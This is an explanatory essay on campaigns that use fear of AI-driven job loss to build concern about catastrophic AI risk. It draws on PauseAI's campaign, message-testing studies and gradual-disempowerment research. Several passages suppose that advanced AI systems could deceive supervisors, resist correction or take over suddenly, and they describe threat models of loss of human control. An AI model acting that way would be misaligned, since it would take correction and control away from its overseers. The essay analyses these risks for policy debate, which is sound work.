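# Using fear of job loss to build concern about catastrophic AI risk

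## What is the job-loss appeal, and what must it achieve?

A job-loss appeal is an argument or campaign that uses AI's threat to jobs to try to build concern about catastrophic AI risk, or support for limits meant to reduce it. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The people who make the appeal mostly care about catastrophe, but they begin with jobs because the public already worries about them and because they doubt that governments will restrain AI companies until many voters ask for it.

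A clear example is *AI is not just coming for your job*, the web page for a 2026 campaign by PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than fifteen countries.

### PauseAI's page, step by step

PauseAI opens by saying that AI companies are racing to automate every job on the planet, including the reader's. As proof, it says that OpenAI defines its mission as building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This slightly misdescribes OpenAI's charter, which uses those words to define artificial general intelligence and states the mission as ensuring that such intelligence benefits all of humanity. The point mostly holds, since OpenAI does intend to build artificial general intelligence. PauseAI then lists occupations, from lawyers and radiologists to drivers, but gives no employment figures. Because the claim is about what the companies intend, good labour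 statistics do little to refute it, but a reader who expects the companies to fail has little reason for alarm.

PauseAI then turns from income to influence, saying the real question is what becomes of a society whose former workers "no longer have a seat at the table". It calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg" and describes two other problems. The first is that companies and public bodies already let AI systems decide who gets hired, who gets a loan and who gets bail. The second is that AI companies want to build systems more capable than humans in every domain, including building more powerful AI, while their own researchers admit that they don't know how to keep such systems under human control. PauseAI adds that Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists have warned that this could end in human extinction.

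PauseAI argues that job loss and extinction risk have a common origin, "the same race", in which one group of companies pursuing one goal threatens to cause both. It does not argue that unemployment leads to extinction. A reader can accept the claim about jobs and reject the one about extinction, because software that does an accountant's work does not necessarily escape human control. To get from the first claim to the second, the reader must also accept that systems able to do *every* job would be capable enough to resist correction.

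The page ends by demanding a pause on the most dangerous AI systems until their builders prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. The demand doesn't mention wages, retraining or layoffs, and PauseAI says openly that "This is not a campaign to save any one job." The pause would end once safety was proven, so a model that passed the evaluators' tests could still put accountants out of work. Readers who agree can write to an elected official, join a local chapter, or send in a story of how AI has affected them.

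Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, and da Rui explain the campaign's design in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising post from about June 2026. They describe worries about employment as "an accessible entry point" to a conversation about catastrophic risk. They think politicians have already heard good arguments but lack a reason to act on them. Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 and then asked for more public support.

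### The terms

*Displacement* is the loss of tasks or jobs because a machine now does the work. It comes in degrees. For example, a translator who now spends the day correcting machine drafts has lost some tasks but still has a job.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 and no longer is. Most proposals to reduce catastrophic risk apply only to frontier models, but an employer can use a cheaper, older model to cut staff.

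*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. It is one of several routes to catastrophe. *Our position on AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, lists others, including biological and chemical attacks, the escalation of a nuclear confrontation, extreme concentration of power, and "economic disempowerment". So the institute, at least, already counts part of the worry about work among the devastating risks.

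*Salience* is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, which is different from their opinion about it. Someone may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity but still choose a candidate based on rents. Much of the case for the job-loss appeal depends on this difference. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns on everyday concerns can make AI politically salient and so create "policy demand" for structural measures. In its message test, jobs and children ranked highest and extinction ranked lowest.

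### Three tasks

Campaigners need the appeal to get people's attention, extend their worry about jobs to AI catastrophe, and build support for a policy that reduces catastrophic risk. It can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

Attention is the easiest to observe. For the French chapter's part in the jobs campaign, da Rui and Fournes report a survey covered by *Le Monde*, an op-ed in *Le Nouvel Obs*, three simultaneous demonstrations, more than seventy personal testimonies and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. These are respectable results for a small organisation, but they measure coverage and participation, not whether a person who sent in a story about losing translation work became afraid of any larger risk from AI.

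*Carry-over* is the extent to which raising worry about jobs also raises worry about catastrophe. There is slight evidence that it can be weak. In a comment under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances around AI. This is one volunteer's impression, and it covers all recruits, including those who never saw a message about jobs. But these people joined a group whose whole purpose is to prevent catastrophe, so carry-over would probably be weaker among people who only read a leaflet.

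The last task is support for a policy that would reduce the risk. Several candidates recur in the debate:

- a pause, which is a halt, temporary or indefinite, to the training of more capable models;
- licensing, which obliges a developer to get government approval before training or releasing a model;
- a compute threshold, which confines a rule to models trained with more than a stated number of computing operations;
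- a data centre moratorium, which halts the construction of new data centres.

Severance pay and retraining may be excellent policies, but they are not on the list because they would not change the training of frontier models.

A job-loss appeal can succeed at one task and fail at another. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, describes an invented family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at his office, and a developer is building a data centre behind the neighbourhood school. Suppose a job-loss appeal gets him to follow the subject. He may blame his employer and press for a notice period before any AI-related layoff, in which case the appeal has won his attention without making him worry about catastrophic risk. Or he may come to fear loss of control, but oppose a pause because he concludes that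 America had better build the most powerful systems before China does. Or he may fight the data centre and win, and the developer may then build it two counties away.

He could also skip the middle task and back a pause because he expects it to keep him employed, without ever thinking about extinction. Something like this may have happened in London in February 2026, when about 300 people marched past the offices of AI companies. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come out of concern about present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly that closed the day. The account is the organisers' own and gives no numbers. If it is right, campaigners can sometimes do without carry-over, but this kind of support lasts only as long as a pause looks like the best protection against whatever harm first worried the supporter. The father in Ohio might stop backing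 a pause if the government offered generous wage insurance instead.

### Three uses of job loss

Advocates bring up jobs for different reasons, and each reason exposes the appeal to a different kind of failure.

Some campaigners use job loss as an opening topic. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that his main concern is extinction, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes a similar case, and calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms" that will bring people to protests. This approach does not require job loss to have any causal connection with catastrophe. It does require people who are worried about jobs to become concerned about catastrophic risk as well, because otherwise the campaigner has built a movement about employment.

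Others treat job loss as a cause of catastrophe. They argue that employers and states have to take some account of ordinary people because they depend on their work and taxes, and that people will lose this influence as AI takes over the work. The slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the people on whom these depend is called *gradual disempowerment*. PauseAI hints at the idea in its line about a seat at the table but doesn't develop it. Transformer is more direct, calling loss of control and gradual disempowerment "natural extensions" of concentrated power and job displacement. If the causal claim is true, a worker who fears replacement is already looking at an early stage of the catastrophe, and the campaigner has much less persuading to do. Otherwise, job loss is only a way to open the conversation.

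Job loss can also be the basis of an alliance between groups with different aims. The partners need only a shared demand and don't have to change each other's minds about extinction. PauseAI's British branch organised the London march with Pull the Plug and other groups that PauseAI (2026) describes as focused on "existing societal harms". PauseAI US, a separate organisation, takes a similar approach. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, said in Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI if they agree with its proposed solutions.

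An alliance of people with different worries about AI would struggle most to agree on a shared demand. Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together despite many internal quarrels because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She was unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a comparable goal. The article found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superhuman machines.

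A single campaign can combine these uses. PauseAI's page uses job loss as an opening topic for individual readers, while its chapters use the same campaign to seek unions and creative workers as partners.

### From the 2023 letters to the 2026 walkout

Job loss appeared early in the public campaign against catastrophic AI risk, but only as a small part of it. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter contains four questions in a row. The first is about propaganda, and the second is "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The third is about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth is about losing control of civilisation. The letter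 does not explain how these questions are connected, or present the pause as a way to save jobs. The six months were for writing shared safety protocols, and economic disruption came up only later, in a request for institutions able to cope with it.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that did not mention jobs. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaving out jobs suited the statement's purpose. According to the preamble in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the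 most severe risks when discussion covered so many others, and a short text would help. The statement was an appeal from experts to other experts and was not aimed at workers worried about their jobs.

By 2025 some advocates had concluded that expert warnings were not enough. In June a writer from Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that a movement would have to connect scattered grievances, including the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which demanded safeguards against AI-generated scripts, walkouts by technology workers, wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms, and insiders' warnings of existential risk. That autumn the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The list of concerns in its *Statement on Superintelligence* starts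 with "human economic obsolescence", previously one question among four, and ends with extinction. The order may simply run from mild to severe. But the press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, also describes the concerns as "beginning with economic displacement", and in it the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, objects to AI "designed to replace people".

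In 2026 the turn towards everyday concerns such as jobs was broad enough to include the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #70* covered layoffs and the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a text from a broad coalition. The policy writer Anton Leicht objected to the turn, warning that a populist movement would end up dropping extinction altogether. New groups started from everyday concerns. Irreplaceable, an American group, opens its home page with jobs, children's safety and electricity bills, and further down calls for a slowdown to prevent AI systems that pose existential risks.

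For its largest action, the same group reversed the order and put extinction before jobs. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the page for a protest on 20 October 2026, lists the partners and then presents September statements by AI company staff and executives, including an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. Careers, privacy and the climate come afterwards. The partners included the trade union National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch and Stop the AI Race. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) confirms that the protest went ahead. Irreplaceable evidently judged that it could lead with extinction because the companies' own people were now talking about it in public.

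## Does losing jobs to AI make catastrophe more likely?

Job loss from AI may make catastrophe more likely, depending on how the two are connected. They could have a common cause, if the same general ability lets an AI system replace workers and do great harm. Job loss could itself raise the risk by reducing people's influence or destabilising their societies. Or people may merely associate the two because both involve AI. A campaigner can use any of these links to win an audience, but slowing job loss would reliably lower the risk only if job loss is one of its causes.

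### Common cause and mere association

PauseAI's claim that both threats come from "the same race" is a common-cause argument. An AI system able to do most office jobs would have to plan weeks ahead, write software, persuade people and recover from its own mistakes. With those abilities it could also break into computer networks, deceive its supervisors or help someone build a weapon. Drago and Laine (2025) accept both parts of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power. They think the leading companies may soon build systems that outperform humans at most paid work, and that such a system would be a security threat in its own right if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. They refer readers to other people's work for the second claim.

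If job loss and catastrophic risk are connected only because advances in AI cause both, slowing job loss reduces the risk only when it also slows AI development. For example, a law against replacing radiologists with software would protect their jobs in hospitals, but it wouldn't stop the software's developer from training its next model.

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) want campaigners to turn anger about automation into a ban on frontier research. They think a ban on deployment alone could raise the risk, because investors would keep funding research while they waited for the law to change. Companies would then release far more capable models all at once, without having learned from gradual use how they behave. But Sterri and Skjelbred also argue that money for AI research will dry up unless investors can expect profitable products. If so, a deployment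 ban would also cut research funding, and protecting jobs would slow the development of dangerous models. They do not say which effect would be larger.

The link between job loss and catastrophic risk is also weaker than the slogan implies. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a 21 per cent fall in online job posts for writing and coding after the release of ChatGPT, a system far too weak to escape human control. Conversely, a laboratory could train a dangerous model and keep it on its own servers, where it would put nobody out of work. Unemployment figures are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the newest models are.

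A reader of Transformer objected to its claim that loss of control is a natural extension of job displacement, writing that unemployment is a problem of governance, not safety. The same reader believes that AI will take everyone's job. These views are consistent, since advanced AI could cause both job loss and loss of control without either one leading to the other.

The link is weaker still when AI didn't cause the layoffs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that whether AI caused a company's layoffs matters less politically than whom the public blames. A retailer that hired too many people and blames AI for the cuts gives campaigners as good a story as one that did replace workers with AI, but preventing its layoffs would not change the risk of catastrophe.

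### From lost wages to lost power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how losing jobs to AI could make catastrophe more likely, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, boycott, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Anyone who wants a thriving economy or a strong state therefore has to keep people healthy, capable and fairly cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Drago and Laine similarly argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people out of self-interest, because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power.

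The path begins when employers stop needing their workers. Drago and Laine give the example of technology companies that gave staff free meals and did their laundry because they could not make money without those workers. An employer who can buy the same work from an AI system has no reason to offer such perks, or eventually a job. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors first, then dismiss the juniors they have, and then work upwards through management. An employer who would rather keep the staff can do so only until cheaper competitors take the customers. Strikes also lose their force, because the work continues without the strikers.

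Lower pay then gives people less influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay has made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If pay shrinks towards zero and no other income replaces it, businesses have less and less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

Both texts base the next step, about the state, on a comparison with *rentier states*, whose governments live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government funded by taxes on workers gains when those workers are educated and productive, so even selfish rulers have a reason to build schools and run honest courts. Rulers funded by oil have less reason to do so, because they mainly need infrastructure to export it. Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the *intelligence curse*: governments and companies that earn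 their money from AI lose the incentive to invest in people. They expect it to be stronger than the oil version, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices.

Those soldiers and officials matter as much as the money because they come from the population and can refuse an order to act against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated weapons and surveillance would weaken this check and might let a government stop a protest before it grew. Revolution, the last resort of people without a vote, could then fail too.

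In the end, citizens may still hold elections while AI systems draft and interpret the laws and advise the politicians who pass them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but decide little of importance, and a harsher one, in which AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

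Even the comfortable ending would be a catastrophe if it were permanent, but permanence is hard to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet either condition. If a country's workers lost their leverage for thirty years and then won it back, the harm would be great, but it would not be a catastrophe in this sense.

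On this path, slowing job loss should lower the risk, because people keep their leverage as long as employers and governments need them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the displacement of human labour as a step towards a gradual loss of control. In its model, much of the protection has to come from managing how AI enters society and meeting people's economic needs. But Kulveit and colleagues think rules that limit AI's role would "serve mostly as stopgaps", because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries that kept people in charge could fall behind those that did not.

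Drago and Laine oppose pausing AI because a pause would give great power to whoever enforced it, and they cite PauseAI's proposal for a global regulator as an example. They would rather build defences against misuse and tools that keep people economically useful. This is awkward for campaigners who hope to use their argument to win support for a pause, because a worker could accept every step of it and still reject the campaign's main demand.

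### An illustrative comparison

Two hypothetical countries, Wageland and Computeland, each collect 100 billion dollars a year in revenue. The figures are invented, and for simplicity, wage taxes rise and fall in proportion to wages.

| Billions of dollars | Wageland | Computeland |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from taxes on wages | 80 | 15 |
| Revenue from AI firms | 5 | 75 |
| Other revenue | 15 | 10 |
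| Loss if a tenth of wage earners strike for a year | 8 | 1.5 |
| Net result of a school programme that costs 2 and raises wages by 5 per cent | +2 | −1.25 |
| Loss if a firm paying a third of the AI revenue leaves | 1.7 | 25 |

Computeland's dependence on one industry has precedents. Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue at 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway. Corporate taxes of every kind made up 11.5 per cent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue for signs that the intelligence curse is taking hold.

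In Wageland, a finance minister who cared only about revenue would fund the schools and settle the strike. In Computeland, the same minister would cancel the schools, wait for the strikers to give up and grant the AI firm nearly anything it asked for. But ministers also care about votes. Computeland's citizens could elect a government that spends AI money on schools, and that government could easily afford the 1.25 billion. The revenue argument shows only that it would have no financial reason to be generous. Anyone who concludes that citizens will lose their influence must also believe that elections, courts and human soldiers will stop constraining the people in charge.

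### Shorter routes through unrest

Gradual disempowerment requires AI to replace people in most of what they do, but mass unemployment could raise the risk of catastrophe well before then. Sterri and Skjelbred raise this as an objection to their own strategy and describe three ways unemployment might multiply existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent ruin.

One way job losses could make catastrophe more likely is by increasing the risk of misuse. That risk depends on how widely available a technology is and how many skilled people are willing to do harm with it, and mass layoffs among the highly educated could increase that number. Sterri and Skjelbred cite research on economic conditions and suicide terrorism, and on young populations and political violence. Very few unemployed chemists become terrorists, but a few would be enough if they had a sufficiently powerful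 tool.

Rapid unemployment could also produce an authoritarian or fascist backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred think this would indirectly raise the risk by making it harder for countries to cooperate on restraining AI. Finally, they suggest that unemployment could increase international tension, which could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely even if AI played no part in either. Their support for this is thin, because the source they cite is about measuring geopolitical risk, not unemployment. They don't estimate the size of any of these effects.

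All three channels depend on hardship and instability, so generous unemployment pay might weaken them even if nobody got a job back. Such pay would do much less to restore the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

In *Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, a forum writer with a background in finance describes another way job loss could make catastrophe more likely. If an AI system went badly wrong during a depression, governments already struggling with falling wages and civil unrest might be unable to respond. The writer's personal guess is that AI has a 30 to 50 per cent chance of causing sustained unemployment of around 20 per cent or more within twenty years, and that this is roughly ten times as likely as an acute major catastrophe. The claim about governments is easier to believe than these estimates, because it requires only that a country in crisis would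 handle a second crisis badly.

Hazra and colleagues use some of the same ideas to argue that AI safety researchers should make the future of work a priority. They write that researchers now concentrate on misuse and rogue systems, but that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's agency and economic dignity at work. They cite *Gradual Disempowerment* on the loss of influence. They also borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an AI takeover, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a shock brings it down. They consider declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI to be accumulative harms. Their proposed remedies include better unemployment insurance, retraining, and royalties for the writers and artists whose work trains AI models.

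They say little about how falling prosperity would lead to collapse. Most of their case concerns fairness to workers, so it would hold even if catastrophe were impossible. They also doubt that slowing AI would work, since development could move elsewhere. They want researchers to release models openly to weaken the largest companies' control of the industry. Open release might help workers in small firms, but it would also give more people access to powerful tools, which is the other half of Sterri and Skjelbred's misuse channel.

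### Objections and replies

A misaligned AI system could seize control of a country even if it had full employment. People who argue that job loss makes catastrophe more likely mostly accept this. Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as an alternative to sudden takeover, but do not deny that a takeover could happen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts their argument but writes that things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically" if developers fail to align a superhuman system. He still thinks gradual disempowerment matters a great deal, because it could ruin a world that had escaped the faster disasters. Protecting jobs would not reduce the risk of a sudden takeover unless it also slowed AI development.

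A critic guesses in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that risks of this kind are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If that is roughly right, keeping people employed to preserve their influence would address a small part of the total danger. But these risks overlap, because much of what Drago and Laine expect job loss to bring is concentrated power. They say little about extinction, which they call the "absolute worst case". When a reader of the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* complained that the text avoided the subject, the reply was that it was written mainly for people outside the forum and that catastrophic risks short of extinction were enough to justify work on safety.

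Another objection is that societies could tax AI firms, share out the money and keep their political rights. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on government payments lose their economic leverage over the government, which gains leverage over them.

Evidence from oil states supports both sides. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI would make revolts easier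 to suppress. Other advocates overstate the comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

Norway is the optimists' best example. Its oil fund holds more than 300,000 dollars per inhabitant, and it is still one of the world's strongest democracies. Drago and Laine respond that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and that few countries can say the same. They cite a study in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. For rich democracies, where most frontier AI companies are based, this finding is more reassuring than the essays' general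 tone. But Norway is an incomplete test, because it gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and no state has yet managed without its people's work.

Economists often point out that earlier automation did not disempower citizens. Hazra and colleagues fairly summarize the argument that the Industrial Revolution displaced artisans but created whole new industries, and that computers later did something similar. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones. For example, someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. An AI system that can also make that judgement leaves people with less work to move into. The reply is sound if AI comes to do nearly all cognitive work, including whatever new jobs it creates, but it fails if people keep doing a large share of valuable work. Current wages can't settle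 the matter because, in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, pay rises at first and then collapses before automation is complete. Rising wages in the early years are therefore compatible with their forecast, which also makes it difficult to test at that stage.

Jedlička thinks the forecast leaves out politics. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe people sliding towards powerlessness with little organised resistance, and treat a worldwide outcome as likely even though the European Union, China and the United States have very different policies on AI and work. He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the later Swing Riots against threshing machines. He adds that today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect automated policing to contain it and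 countries that hold back to lose out to their competitors. Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed, and he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly asks whether societies could respond to the problems as they emerge. They probably could at first, while employers and governments still need people. A strike by nurses or programmers is powerful only while nobody else can do their work, so by Kulveit and colleagues' account, resistance is most likely to succeed before most jobs have gone.

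## Does job loss move people more than extinction does?

If resistance works best while employers still need their workers, campaigners have to know which warning will get people to act early. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers the most direct American comparison, a message test in which jobs ranked highest and extinction lowest. Americans do find warnings about jobs more compelling when they have to choose, but it is much less certain that such warnings change what people think or do. Experiments that measured this mostly found small effects or none.

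### The Seismic test

Two of the paper's four authors, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk. The other two work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They write as members of the AI safety community who were moved by early warnings of mortal danger. They have a stake in finding a message that works, but no obvious reason to want warnings about extinction to be less effective than warnings about job loss.

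An online survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The answers were weighted by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

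Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children all did about equally well, but one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled the mental health theme down. Without it, that theme's average was zero, neither good nor bad. A theme's score can evidently depend a lot on wording when only three messages represent it.

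The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but the detailed results are less uniform. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. People over 65 with adult children engaged most strongly with children and jobs. A campaigner therefore has less reason to avoid talking about extinction with students than with pensioners. These exceptions are less reliable than the overall order, since one age group in a sample of this size may contain only one or two hundred people.

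### How the scoring works

Asking people to pick the best and worst items in a small set is called *maximum difference scaling*. Forcing a choice separates themes that would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary rating scale, where many people would call every warning very important. In the Seismic test, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it. In an invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

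| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The scores add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst answer. A negative score means only that a message did worse than the others, since somebody who found all four warnings alarming would still have to call one of them the weakest.

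For the same reason, the scores do not show how much any message moves people. Suppose 20 in 100 people would sign a petition for AI regulation without reading anything. The same table could result if the jobs message raised that number to 22 and the extinction message raised it to 21, in which case the choice between them would hardly matter. It could also result if the jobs message raised the number to 40, or if both messages lowered it and the extinction message lowered it more.

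To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed a control group that read no message. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments that had one, in a project with 8,255 participants. All the messages concerned bias in AI, so the experiments can't settle the question about jobs, but they give an idea of how large a shift a message can produce. Among the messages behind the institute's recommendations, the largest shift relative to the control group was about seven per cent.

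The Seismic test also measured what people said would move them, not whether they signed a petition or rang a representative. This matters especially for jobs. In focus groups, people cared deeply about employment but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this could honestly choose the jobs message every time and respond by enrolling in a course. The paper still recommends jobs as a theme, alongside children and relationships.

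### Why extinction might do badly

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations. The first is *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or reject the message and hold on to their existing beliefs. The second is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication, which would make it seem unrealistic that AI could improve itself into something dangerous within a few years. The third is the *self-reference effect*, the tendency to remember and engage with information more easily when it relates to one's own life. Job loss is easier to relate to than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced, because many people have lost a job or watched a relative lose one.

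The paper acknowledges that it infers all this from research in other fields and has no direct experimental evidence about AI. Its results fit the self-reference effect better than they fit a fear of death. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten death on a huge scale, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The paper's discussion of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also supports this interpretation. It says the film affected opinion and policy because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, people can face a story about mass death when they have something to compare it with, and a serious AI accident could make warnings of extinction easier to take in.

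The paper also uses Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 extinction statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park later that year. In August 2025, news about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot, led to a sharp rise in searches for AI suicide and more searches for AI regulation. The paper attributes this partly to the *availability heuristic*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The search data is better evidence for campaigning about children than about jobs.

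People may also respond differently to extinction when they read more than one line about it. In a pilot study by Wilson, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent said the same of their support for federal regulation. People don't judge very reliably how much an article has changed their minds, and the pilot did not compare extinction with job loss. But its result is hard to reconcile with the Seismic paper's suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject.

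### A British trial with a real petition

A British trial supports the finding that job loss moves people more than extinction does. Social Change Lab proposed experiments on different AI harms in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding application that describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In March 2026, the lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, gives the main results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

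The index seems to be relative, with the most mobilising harm set at 100, so a score of 14 need not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. Jobs still scored well above extinction, in a different country and with a different method, but well below the environment, which was not one of the six themes in the Seismic test. A campaigner who read only the American results might conclude that jobs are the best topic available, rather than the best of the six tested.

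More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of action than a stated preference, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show whether people who read about jobs signed more often than people who read about extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This could explain why job loss did not score higher despite being such a common worry, because someone who treats a layoff as a personal problem to solve by retraining has nobody in particular to be angry with.

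For real-world confirmation, the same post compares the roughly 300 people on PauseAI's London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a local petition takes far less effort than marching through London, and neither action was mainly about jobs.

Campaigners can sometimes combine warnings about job loss and catastrophe. The most successful script in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which is based on focus groups, began with jobs and other current problems and ended with catastrophe.

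### What happens when people read that AI will take jobs

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether a warning about jobs changes anyone's mind, which the Seismic study did not do. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The first was told this would happen by 2026, the second by 2030 and the third by 2060. The control group got no date.

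In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the people who read a warning, taken together, worried more about technological unemployment than the control group did, but the two groups did not differ in the policies they wanted. Warnings with nearer dates generally did not increase support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. Urgency did not produce the demands for action in this experiment that campaigners count on when they say that mass job loss is only a year or two away.

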